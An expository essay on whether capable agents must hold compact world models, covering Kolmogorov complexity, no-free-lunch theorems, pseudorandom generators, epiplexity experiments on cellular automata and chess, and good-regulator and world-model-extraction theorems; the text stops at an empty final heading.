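# Do capable agents need compressible world models, and when does that fail?

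## The question and the ideas it rests on

A world model is information that can be used to predict what actions will do in an environment. A street map is one example. With a map of Manhattan, a taxi driver can work out where a left turn leads and so plan a trip between any two corners, including a trip nobody has made before. Another driver could instead memorise a separate list of turns for every pair of corners, and on an ordinary day passengers would not notice the difference.

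An agent that does well at many tasks seems to need something like a map of its environment. An agent with limited memory and experience seems able to learn such a map only if the environment has structure that can be described briefly. If both are true, capable AI systems contain compact models of the world, which would affect how they behave in new situations and what sort of goals they end up with.

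A map is much smaller than a collection of memorised routes, even for one borough. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) represents Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. A driver with the map needs only those streets and a short procedure for searching them. A driver who memorises routes needs one for each ordered pair of intersections, or about 21 million. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reports a median of 32 moves between sampled pairs, so the memorised routes would contain roughly 670 million moves. When the city closes a street, the driver with the map crosses out one line and plans again, while the memoriser is left with faulty routes throughout the collection.

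Vafa and colleagues looked for this difference in transformers, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. They trained the networks on turn-by-turn directions without showing them a map. A network trained only on shortest routes found the shortest path in 97% of its answers for pairs of intersections absent from its training. The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66% when they replaced 1% of turns, and to 6% when they replaced 10%. This network seemed to lack a usable map, but Beckmann and colleagues found a faithful street map inside another of these networks, which had learned from random walks through the city. Its errors came from losing track of its own position on that map. Behaviour alone, whether successful or not, is therefore poor evidence of what a system contains.

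### Agents, models and training

An agent is any system that chooses actions in an environment, such as a taxi driver or a chess program. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action based on its goal and what it has observed. For example, a taxi driver's policy might be to go north at a certain corner when the destination is Harlem. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the policy as π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the history h of observations and actions so far and the task g.

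"World model" is a less settled term. Zhu notes that researchers apply it to video generators, learned simulators and several other things, and that a policy can contain a model implicitly. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) defines world models as "compact, queryable descriptions of how an environment can change". If world models are compact by definition, the question of whether a competent agent's model has to be compact is already settled. The broader sense covers information of any size from which one can predict the effects of actions, whether the agent stores it explicitly or it is only implicit in the policy. In this sense even the memorised routes contain a world model, because a reader could reconstruct from them every street that some route uses.

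A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The training data are the examples used to set the parameters, which for the Manhattan networks were millions of sequences of turns. Gradient descent sets the parameters by repeatedly changing them by small amounts in the direction that reduces the error. If the network gave a probability of 0.3 to the turn the taxi took, gradient descent shifts each parameter slightly to raise that probability. Generalisation is correct performance on inputs, tasks or environments absent from training, such as finding a good route between two corners that no training ride connected.

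Training data alone never determine the answer for cases outside the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6 will probably continue with 8, but infinitely many rules fit those numbers, and most of them give a different next number. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one function over another when both fit the data.

The usual measure of how briefly one can state something is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it, with no limit on running time. A million zeros have low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. For a million coin flips there is almost certainly no program much shorter than one that quotes the whole sequence. An object is compressible if it has a description much shorter than a full list of its contents. (A short description may still be slow to run or hard for training to find.)

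Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant, the length of a translator from one language to another. The constant hardly matters for long objects. But Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that for one particular object, the choice of language can make the difference arbitrarily large.

No program can compute the complexity of every string, meaning the length of the shortest program that prints it. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) proves this by contradiction. Suppose some program M could compute it. Then a slightly longer program could run M on one string after another and print the first string whose complexity exceeds some number B. That program consists of M, a few fixed instructions and the number B, which takes only about 2 log B bits to write down. For a large enough B, the whole program is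 shorter than B bits, yet it prints a string whose shortest program is supposed to be longer than B bits. People can still find upper limits on complexity. For example, a zip file together with the program that unpacks it is one description of the contents, so the shortest description can't be longer than the two combined.

### Most objects have no short description

A counting argument shows that compressible strings are rare. There are 2^n strings of n binary digits. Shortening one of them by more than c bits requires a program of fewer than n − c bits. There are only 2^(n−c) − 1 programs of length 0 to n − c − 1, and each outputs at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2^c can be shortened by more than c bits. However long the strings are, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than 20. Bédard observes that the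 true share is even lower, because some short programs never halt and others produce the same output. Switching to another programming language changes which strings are compressible, but the same limit on their number applies.

The same count applies to functions, and so to anything an agent might have to learn. A function that gives a yes or no for each setting of seven binary inputs, such as whether to brake given seven sensor readings, has to cover 2^7 = 128 settings. Any such function can be written as a lookup table, which stores the answer for each setting separately. The table is a string of 128 bits, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. One of them, "at least four of the seven bits are ones", takes only nine words to state. But fewer than one function in 2^64, or about one in 18 billion billion, has a program less than half as long as its table. For nearly all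 the others, the table is close to the shortest possible description.

### No learner beats chance on every target

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, show what this means for learning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. That makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. A learner has tried six kinds and must guess whether the other two are tasty. There are four possible answers for those two. Whatever the learner guesses, it gets both right in one of the four cases, one right in two cases and none right in the last, so its average error across the cases is one half.

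The argument applies to any learner, however capable, and to problems of any size. With the seven-sensor rule, a learner that has seen 100 of the 128 settings still faces 2^28 possible completions, about 268 million, and averaged over all of them it gets 14 of the 28 unseen answers right. The average is the same whether the learner favours simple rules, favours complicated ones, or flips a coin, because any gains on some targets are cancelled by losses on others. When a learner does succeed, its inductive bias must have matched the part of the world it was learning about.

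The theorems show that all learning methods do equally well on an average that gives every possible target equal weight, so readers go too far when they conclude that no method is better than any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this weighting amounts to assuming from the start that learning is impossible, because it makes each unseen answer a fresh coin flip. By the counting argument, almost all of these targets are also incompressible. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether real data are like that by using trained networks to compress the labels in standard image collections and tables of records. The labels compressed to well below the length that random labels would need. They conclude that real problems share enough structure for one flexible learner with a preference for simple answers to do well on a wide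 range of them. This conclusion is based on existing data, and no theorem guarantees that it will hold in a new environment.

Ray Solomonoff had proposed an ideal version of such a learner in the 1960s. It considers every program that could have produced the observations so far and gives each a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x), where M(x) is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with the sequence x. Measured in bits, this learner's total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, roughly the length of that predictor's own program, however long the sequence runs. But the learner itself is not computable. Following an argument of Hilary Putnam's, Sterkenburg shows that no computable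 predictor succeeds on every computable sequence. For any such predictor, one can construct a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which it assigns a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns to predict it. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, nevertheless defend Solomonoff's scheme as a formal account of inductive reasoning, and *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) applies it to current AI. Sterkenburg is sceptical because, with a suitable choice of universal machine, any computable predictor counts as an approximation to the ideal, and every approximation loses the guarantee that made the ideal attractive.

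### The argument in four claims

With these ideas in place, the argument about capable agents comes apart into four claims.

1. Broad competence requires a world model.
2. A bounded agent, one with limited memory and experience, can hold such a model only if what matters in the environment is compressible.
3. Training tends to find the compressed form.
4. Advanced systems will therefore generalise by compact structure, and hold their goals in terms of it.

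Richens, Everitt and Abel state the claim about competence as a theorem in *General agents need world models*: any agent that can generalise across multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and one can extract that model from its policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act at random some of the time. An agent that reached a wide range of goals, but whose policy gave no usable predictions however it was queried, would refute claim 1. Given the proofs, such an agent would have to be competent in the everyday sense without meeting the theorems' conditions. The taxi driver with 21 million memorised routes is not a counterexample, because one can recover the streets from the routes.

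That driver does show why the second claim has to mention limits. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* asks when a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one, and the standard worry is that the system might only be looking up responses in a memorised table. *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* points out that every finite environment has some finite lookup table that performs very well, so we can't infer structure from performance alone. But according to *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, even the most efficiently encoded tables keep growing with the number of entries. A bounded agent therefore eventually runs out of room. A small agent that did well in an environment where the relevant facts had no short description would refute the second claim. "Relevant" has to be defined in advance, or a defender could dismiss any counterexample by declaring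 that the incompressible part never mattered. We can define it using the tasks, so that a fact is relevant if an agent that gets it wrong performs worse, as a taxi driver would by getting the streets wrong but not the colour of the doors.

Claim 3 is that when a short description exists, gradient descent usually finds it with a practical amount of data and computing time. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) argues that the networks themselves favour short descriptions. Evidence against the claim would include short rules that training fails to discover with any feasible amount of data and computing time, and networks that keep memorising when a short rule fits the same data. Because the claim is about a tendency, such failures would refute it only if they were common among the tasks on which people train real systems.

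Claim 4 matters most and is the hardest to test, because it concerns systems more advanced than any yet examined. A taxi-driving system might have learned the goal "get the passenger to the address", or it might have a patchwork of habits that produced the same trips during training. Evidence against compact structure would be a highly capable system that succeeded on new tasks by using thousands of narrow rules and whose failures couldn't be predicted from any short description, or one whose aims shifted with superficial details of the situation. The inference from the first three claims to claim 4 can be challenged separately. A system could have an accurate, compact map of the whole city and still have a muddle of unrelated aims about where to drive. In that case, the first three claims would be true and the conclusion about goals would be false.

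## Compressible, learnable and random are three different things

Claims 2 and 3 are separate because a lack of compressibility explains only some of the failures of neural networks. A network can also fail on data that have a very short description, either because the description takes too long to run or because training never finds it. In each case the error rate is no better than guessing, so the failure alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

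A function that gives a yes or no for 20 input bits has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs, so its lookup table takes 1,048,576 bits. A random function, made by flipping a coin for each input, typically has no description much shorter than the table, by the same counting argument as before. A learner can only guess its answers for inputs it hasn't seen.

A parity function outputs yes when an odd number of the bits in a chosen subset of its inputs, such as bits 3, 7 and 12, are ones. Specifying the subset takes 20 bits, one per input, and the rest is a few lines of code that are the same for every parity function. The lookup table is about 52,000 times as long as those 20 bits, and computing an answer only requires counting at most 20 ones. Yet gradient descent can do as badly on a parity function as on the random function, and when it does, the cause can't be that the function is incompressible.

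### Short programs whose output looks random

A pseudorandom generator is a short, fast program that stretches a random seed into a much longer string that no fast procedure can tell from coin flips. Suppose it turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. Anyone who has the program and the seed can reproduce the output, so its Kolmogorov complexity is at most 256 bits plus the length of the program. An observer with unlimited time could run the program on every seed and check whether any produces the string, but there are 2^256 seeds, or about 10^77, which is too many to try in practice.

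Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, take the exact definition from cryptography. Let G be a program that stretches k bits into n bits, and let D be any test that reads an n-bit string and answers 1 or 0 in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k. G is a pseudorandom generator if every such test satisfies

|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]| < negl(k),

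where s is a random seed, u is a string of n coin flips, and negl(k) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/k^c for every constant c. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this is equivalent to a statement about prediction: no polynomial-time procedure can guess the next bit from the earlier ones noticeably better than chance. Predicting the next item is also how language models train, so a network trained on the output of a secure generator should stay at 50%.

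Such generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is quick to compute but hard to reverse. Given its output for a random input, any polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. The usual example is multiplying two large primes, which is easy, but recovering the primes from their product seems to be hard.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that a computer can't quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If P = NP, any function that is quick to compute would also be quick to reverse, because checking a proposed input takes only one run of the function. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) ranks P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has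 been proved, and doubts that AI will settle it soon. Others are more hopeful. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs in November of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that researchers had regarded as a warm-up since the 1970s. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, quote Aaronson as feeling that a proof of P ≠ NP is now "not far", and report that most computer scientists expect P ≠ NP to be true. But proving P ≠ NP wouldn't prove that one-way functions exist, because a one-way function has to be hard to reverse on typical inputs, and P ≠ NP only guarantees that some inputs are hard. Results about pseudorandom generators therefore carry the condition "if one-way functions exist".

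The same condition limits claim 3. Liu and Pass (2020) prove in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that one-way functions exist if and only if no fast algorithm can reliably compute the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) shows that if one-way functions exist, near-optimal compression is hard on average for some source of data that is itself quick to sample from. So if modern cryptography is sound, no practical learner can find every short description, and claim 3 can only be about the data on which people actually train networks.

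Many generators in everyday use do not meet the cryptographic standard, and networks can learn some of them. Tao and Barkeshli (*Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, 2025) trained transformers on permuted congruential generators. Each generator keeps a hidden number s, replaces it at every step with (a·s + c) mod m, then scrambles the bits and outputs some of them. The networks learned to predict sequences whose a and c had not occurred in training, for m up to 2^22. To reach 90% accuracy, they needed about ½√m numbers from a sequence as input, which is 1,024 for the largest m. The default generator in NumPy, a standard numerical library, has m = 2^128. If the same scaling held at that size, a network would need about 9 × 10^18 numbers.

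Training also became harder as m grew. From m = 2^20 upwards, networks trained directly on the task made almost no progress in 75,000 steps. Training succeeded when Tao and Barkeshli started from a network trained on a smaller m and mixed a few of the easier sequences into the early training data. Whether a network learns a short and fast rule can therefore depend on how it is trained. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) constructs transformers that simulate two common generators, one of them the unscrambled core of the family that Tao and Barkeshli studied. This construction shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that gradient descent will find them.

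### Structure and noise for an observer with limited time

A million zeros and a million bits from a pseudorandom generator both have low Kolmogorov complexity, because short programs can produce them. But an agent can easily predict the zeros, while the generator's bits can look random to it if its computing power is limited. Finzi and colleagues therefore propose two measures that depend on how much computing the observer can do. Epiplexity is the amount of structure the observer can extract from the data, and time-bounded entropy is the amount that still looks random.

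Both come from a two-part code. The sender first sends a program that assigns a probability to each possible dataset, then sends the actual data in a code based on those probabilities. An outcome with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so an outcome with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. For a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, a program that treats the coin as fair leaves a million bits to send. A slightly longer program that includes the 90% figure cuts this to about 469,000 bits, saving far more than the program's extra length. The remaining bits encode noise that no program can remove.

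For data X and a time limit T, let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

among all programs that run within T. Here |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the possible values of X. Epiplexity is the first part, S_T(X) = |P*|, and time-bounded entropy is the second, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]. Fair coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program just says that every string is equally likely. A repeating pattern such as 010101 has little of either.

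To an observer limited to polynomial time, the output of a pseudorandom generator looks almost the same as coin flips. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for such an observer, the entropy of the n-bit output lies between n − 2 − nε and n + c, and its epiplexity is at most c + nε. Here c is a constant and ε is the negligible advantage that the best test has over chance. Almost no string of coin flips has a short code, so a fast program that gave the generator's outputs noticeably short codes could be used to tell them from coin flips. By definition, no fast test can do this noticeably better than chance.

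The generator is a short, fast program that produces exactly these data, but it doesn't count as the best program because the observer lacks the seed. A program with one seed written into it describes that seed's output perfectly but is useless for the others, and a program that worked for all of them would have to search for the seed. In the example with the 256-bit seed, the output has 256 bits of randomness under ordinary information theory, but effectively a million bits for an observer without time for the search.

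Nobody can search through all programs in practice, so Finzi and colleagues estimate both measures by training transformers. A network's loss is the average number of bits it needs to encode the next item. The simpler of their two estimates of epiplexity is the area between the loss curve and its final level. On coin flips the loss never falls, so the area is zero. The area is small for a simple pattern, where the loss drops almost at once, and large when the loss keeps falling for a long time. A more rigorous method trains a second network on data generated by the first and counts the bits needed to guide it, which takes 2 to 10 times as long. The simple estimate is typically several times larger, but both give broadly the same ranking of datasets by structure.

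### Three rules of the same length

Finzi and colleagues tested this on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change together in steps. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so a rule is a list of eight next values, one for each combination. There are therefore 2^8 = 256 rules, numbered by reading the list as a binary number. Every rule takes 8 bits to state, so differences in how well networks learn them can't come from the length of the rule.

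The task was to predict what a row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps. The researchers prepared each starting row by running a random one for 1,000 steps, which removed start-up effects. They trained transformers with one to nine layers and estimated both measures for 100 million tokens of final rows (tokens are the units of data a language model processes).

Rule 15 sets each cell to the opposite of its left-hand neighbour. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out and the row has simply moved 48 places. The networks soon predicted this perfectly, so both entropy and epiplexity were low. On rule 30 the loss did not fall, which gave maximal entropy and no epiplexity, as with a pseudorandom generator. On rule 54 the loss fell slowly and kept falling as the researchers used more computation, so estimated epiplexity was high and estimated entropy was intermediate. Rule 54 produces small patterns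 that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, and a network can learn these regularities without learning to compute the exact answer.

Finzi and colleagues describe the output of rule 30 as inherently intractable to predict with limited computation, which is too strong for this experiment. An ordinary program finds the exact answer with 64 × 48 = 3,072 look-ups in the list of eight, far less arithmetic than the larger transformers perform to predict a single cell. The likelier obstacle is that the computation takes 48 steps in sequence, while the networks had at most nine layers and had to produce the final row directly. In other experiments in the same paper, transformers learned to predict rule 30 perfectly over four steps and over eight. Rule 30's apparent randomness has not been proved either. When Wolfram (2019) offered money for answers in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*,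 it was still an open question whether the centre column, started from a single black cell, ever begins to repeat.

Another experiment, on rule 54 over 64 steps, compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that first wrote out intermediate rows. With little compute, the direct networks gave the shorter two-part code, and their epiplexity rose as they grew. Above a threshold, networks that wrote out every fourth row suddenly did better, and epiplexity fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the networks that wrote out rows had learned to apply the 8-bit rule repeatedly, whereas the direct ones had to learn more and more facts about travelling patterns and collisions. They infer this from the code lengths and did not look for the patterns inside the networks. If they are right, claim 2 needs a qualification, because an agent without the time to run the shortest description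 of its environment may need a much longer model.

### The same data in a different order

In ordinary information theory, describing one half of a dataset, x, and then the other half, y, takes as many bits as describing y and then x. This can fail when computation time is limited. According to *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024), Longpré and Mocas showed in 1993 that it fails for time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity if one-way functions exist. Finzi and colleagues prove a version for time-bounded entropy. Suppose y = f(x), where f is a one-way function that gives a different output for each input. A program given x can compute y without further data, but a program given y can't work out x within the time limit, although y determines x completely.

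Finzi and colleagues tested this in transformers, using eight steps of rule 30 as a stand-in for a one-way function. The transformers predicted the later row from the earlier one perfectly, but in the other direction their loss stayed above the theoretical minimum. The stand-in is imperfect because each final cell depends on only 17 starting cells, so a program can reconstruct a starting row section by section in time that grows only polynomially with the row's length. The excess loss therefore reflects what these networks managed to learn, and a fast program could eliminate it.

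For a more natural test, the researchers took a large collection of chess games from the website Lichess and wrote out each one in two orders, with the final board either after the moves or before them. A network that sees the moves first can work out the board by tracking the pieces, but one that sees the board first has to infer what sort of game could have led to it. The researchers trained networks of 1 million to 160 million parameters on about 5 billion tokens in each order. The order made no difference at small compute budgets, but at larger ones the board-first data had higher entropy and higher epiplexity, meaning that the data were harder to predict but the networks extracted more structure from them.

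The extra structure seemed to be useful. Finzi and colleagues gave networks trained in each order 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two did equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the board-first network was clearly more accurate at judging which side stood better and by how much. The proposed explanation is that working backwards from the board forces a network to represent the position more fully. Familiarity with the format may be a simpler explanation for some of the advantage. The judging task presents a board and then asks for an answer, which is close to the board-first format, while the other network had only seen boards at the end of a game.

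The estimates suggest that most information in ordinary data is noise to a bounded observer. Web text had the most epiplexity, chess came next, and small photographs had the least. Over 99% of the information in the photographs was in unpredictable pixel values. Even for text, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total. This is encouraging for claim 2, because an agent in a world full of incompressible detail may need only the small structured part. But epiplexity doesn't distinguish structure that matters for a task from structure that doesn't. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) notes that high epiplexity does not guarantee success at any particular goal.

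### Where the definition and training disagree

Under the definition of epiplexity, a parity on 20 bits is about as simple as a function can be. The best program for predicting the answers from the inputs contains only some fixed code and the 20 bits that mark the subset, and it leaves no noise. Gradient descent can still miss it, because a guess that gets most of the subset right predicts no better than one that gets it all wrong. The definition takes the best program that runs within the time limit, whether or not any training method would find it. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) likewise describes epiplexity as a measure of the structure available in the data, independent of how learning is carried out.

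Unlike the definition, the estimates depend on training. If a network's loss on a parity never changes, the area between the loss curve and its final level is zero. For a million answers, the estimate would then be a million bits of noise and no structure, whereas under the definition the answers contain no noise and their structure is a few lines of code. Finzi and colleagues list their reliance on one architecture and one learning algorithm among their sources of error and expect the effect to be minor in most cases, but for a parity that training missed, it would account for the entire result. The dependence on training also explains the figures for rule 30. A short program predicts the final row exactly under any time limit that allows 3,072 look-ups, so the maximal entropy in the experiment comes from the transformers used, not from the data.

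A possible remedy, mentioned in a footnote in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, is to consider only the models that a given training procedure can reach with a given architecture. The measure would then track learnability more closely, but its value for the same data would change with every new training method. Until someone develops such a measure, a claim that a network failed because its data were incompressible needs separate evidence for each column in the table below. In the table, "cheap to compute" means that a program can compute the answer from the input quickly, and "found by training" refers to networks that give the answer without writing out intermediate steps.

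| Case | Short description? | Cheap to compute? | Found by training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 15, 48 steps | Yes, an 8-bit rule | Yes, it only shifts the row | Yes, quickly |
| Rule 54, 48 steps | Yes, an 8-bit rule | Yes, 3,072 look-ups | Partly, and more with extra computation |
| Rule 30, 48 steps | Yes, an 8-bit rule | Yes, 3,072 look-ups | No, though networks learned 4 and 8 steps |
| Secure pseudorandom generator, seed unknown | Yes, the program and its seed | Cheap to generate; infeasible to predict, if one-way functions exist | No, though networks learned some weaker generators |
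| Parity on a chosen subset of 20 bits | Yes, about 20 bits plus fixed code | Yes, at most 20 ones to count | Not reliably |
| Typical random function of 20 bits | No, about 1,048,576 bits | Yes, but only with the whole table in memory | Only by memorising; chance on unseen inputs |

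## Does competence require a model of the world?

Claim 1, that broad competence requires a world model, is older than modern AI. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, argued that anything that successfully controls a complex system must model it, and drew the same conclusion about the brain. Their result, known as the good regulator theorem, proves much less than the paper's title suggests, though people still cite it as proof that competent agents contain models. The best support for claim 1 comes from theorems published since 2024.

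### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's theorem concerns a regulator that responds to the state of a system. The state and the response together determine an outcome. For a thermostat, the state is the temperature outside, the response is heating or cooling, and the outcome is the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimizes the outcome's entropy. They prove that the response of the simplest optimal regulator is a function of the system's state, R = h(S), and they call this function a model.

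To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes chooses a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to B. If A is at least as common as B overall, always choosing the response that leads to A in that state would make the outcomes more uneven and lower their entropy. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes. It could still choose randomly between responses with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby exclude this as unnecessary complexity. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) gives an example with three equally likely states. A regulator that tosses a coin in one of them gets one outcome five sixths of the time and another one sixth of the time, for an entropy of 0.65 bits. If it instead always chooses the response that leads to the more common outcome, the entropy is zero.

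Being a function of the state is a very weak requirement, because a function can give the same output for every input. A heater that is permanently on would count as a model of the weather if constant heating made the room's temperature most predictable. Harwood doesn't think it sensible to call such a regulator a model. Judging success by predictability is also odd, since a thermostat that reliably held a room at 350°F would score very well. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, so it never has to infer the state from partial evidence.

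### A repair based on memory

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds conditions under which the word "model" is justified. The regulator receives information in two parts, and when the second part arrives, the regulator has only a summary of the first. For example, a taxi driver might hear a traffic report at breakfast, make some notes, and learn only later where the first passenger wants to go. The notes have to be useful for any destination the passenger might choose.

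Suppose two traffic reports justify different beliefs about the roads, and the best route to at least one destination is different under each belief. A driver who wrote the same notes after both reports would sometimes take the worse route. If every pair of different beliefs has such a destination, optimal driving requires different notes for each belief. If keeping notes also takes effort, the driver should write the same thing after any two reports that justify the same belief. The notes then correspond exactly to the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each possible state of the roads given the report.

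These notes are a model in a meaningful sense, but the conditions are demanding: decisions must be optimal, memory must be as small as possible, and later problems must be varied enough to separate every pair of beliefs. Because the repaired theorem assumes minimal memory, it isn't evidence that agents compress what they know. The notes describe the current state of the roads, but need not describe how the driver's actions would change it.

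Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, take the opposite approach and drop almost all the conditions. In their definition, an agent regulates if, from suitable starting points, it keeps itself and its environment within some acceptable range indefinitely, as when a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25°C. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its sensors. But the beliefs may be trivial. A device with only one internal state, such as a heater that is always on, has one belief, which never changes. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish such a device from an agent with a detailed model, such as a driver with a map. Observers who choose different interpretations could also attribute different beliefs to the same device.

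### How choices reveal probabilities

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reaches a much stronger conclusion by requiring competence at many goals instead of one. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state, every state is reachable from every other, and the rules never change. Action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P_ss′(a), or P for short. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities with bounded error, which is enough to simulate any course of action.

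A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine by a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate δ says how far it may fall short of the best possible performance. For every goal of depth n or less, it must satisfy

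probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest probability that any agent could achieve).

If the best possible agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must reach it at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's training or internal design, except that the agent never acts at random.

The proof is a procedure for extracting the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot tries to pick up a wet glass, and we want to know how often its grip holds. We give it a goal that it can achieve in two ways over ten attempts. It can press a red button first and then have at most k attempts work, or press a blue button first and then have more than k work. The first press shows which option the robot's policy favours. Blue is the better choice when k is small and red when k is large, and the best point to switch is the median number of successes.

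Suppose the grip holds with probability 0.3. The chance of at most two successes in ten attempts is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. An optimal robot therefore presses blue for k = 0, 1 and 2 and red from k = 3 onwards. Switching at 3 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.3. A robot with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse option whenever its chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. More attempts would narrow this range. The procedure uses only the robot's first press, so it doesn't require observing the robot pick up a glass.

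Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one for getting into position and acting and one for the result, and the button press adds one more. Ten attempts therefore make a goal of depth 21. For any depth n greater than 1, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the error is at most 0.1 at n = 51 (which allows 25 attempts) and at most 0.05 at n = 201 (100 attempts). Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, still gives an error of at most 0.1 at n = 501. When P is 0 or 1, the bound is zero, so if each turn on a street map always leads to the same corner, the procedure recovers the map exactly from any agent with δ below 1.

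The bound is much less informative about rare events. For P = 0.01, δ = 0 and n = 51, it is about 0.02, twice the probability. Twenty-five attempts at something with a 1% chance will probably produce no successes, so an optimal agent bets on none. It would make the same bet if the chance were zero or 2%, so it doesn't need to learn the difference to pursue these goals optimally. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with imperfect performance or limited horizons need only sparse models that cover the more common transitions. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still be badly wrong about the chance of a rare accident.

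### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful bound for n = 1, and Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem to show that this isn't just a weakness of the method. The second theorem covers agents whose goals are always to be in one of a given set of states immediately after the next action. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. If all actions had the same effects, any choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities of those effects were, so an optimal policy places no limits on the probabilities.

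The conclusion holds even when actions aren't tied. An agent that prefers one action to another would make the same choice if their chances of success were 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%, so its policy contains a ranking of actions but no way to tell how likely any result is. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, connects this to the weakness of the good regulator theorem, because a constant or otherwise trivial policy can be enough for immediate control but fail when a task requires several coordinated steps. A thermostat can work by reacting to the current temperature, but a robot choosing between attempting a long repair and fetching an engineer needs some idea of how likely the repair is to succeed.

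Richens and colleagues tested their extraction procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They let agents explore at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, then gave them either-or goals of increasing depth. With depth-50 goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents that explored for 500 steps and 0.034 for those that explored for 10,000. For the 10,000-step agents, increasing the depth from 100 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.032 to 0.031. The remaining error probably came from gaps in the agents' knowledge, since 10,000 steps give an average of only 100 observations per state-action pair.

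All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked because their average failure rate was low. But the researchers had built these agents to learn a model and plan with it. The experiment shows that the procedure can find, from the agent's choices alone, a model that is known to exist. It doesn't test whether an agent built without a model would acquire one by becoming competent.

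### How much competence the proof needs

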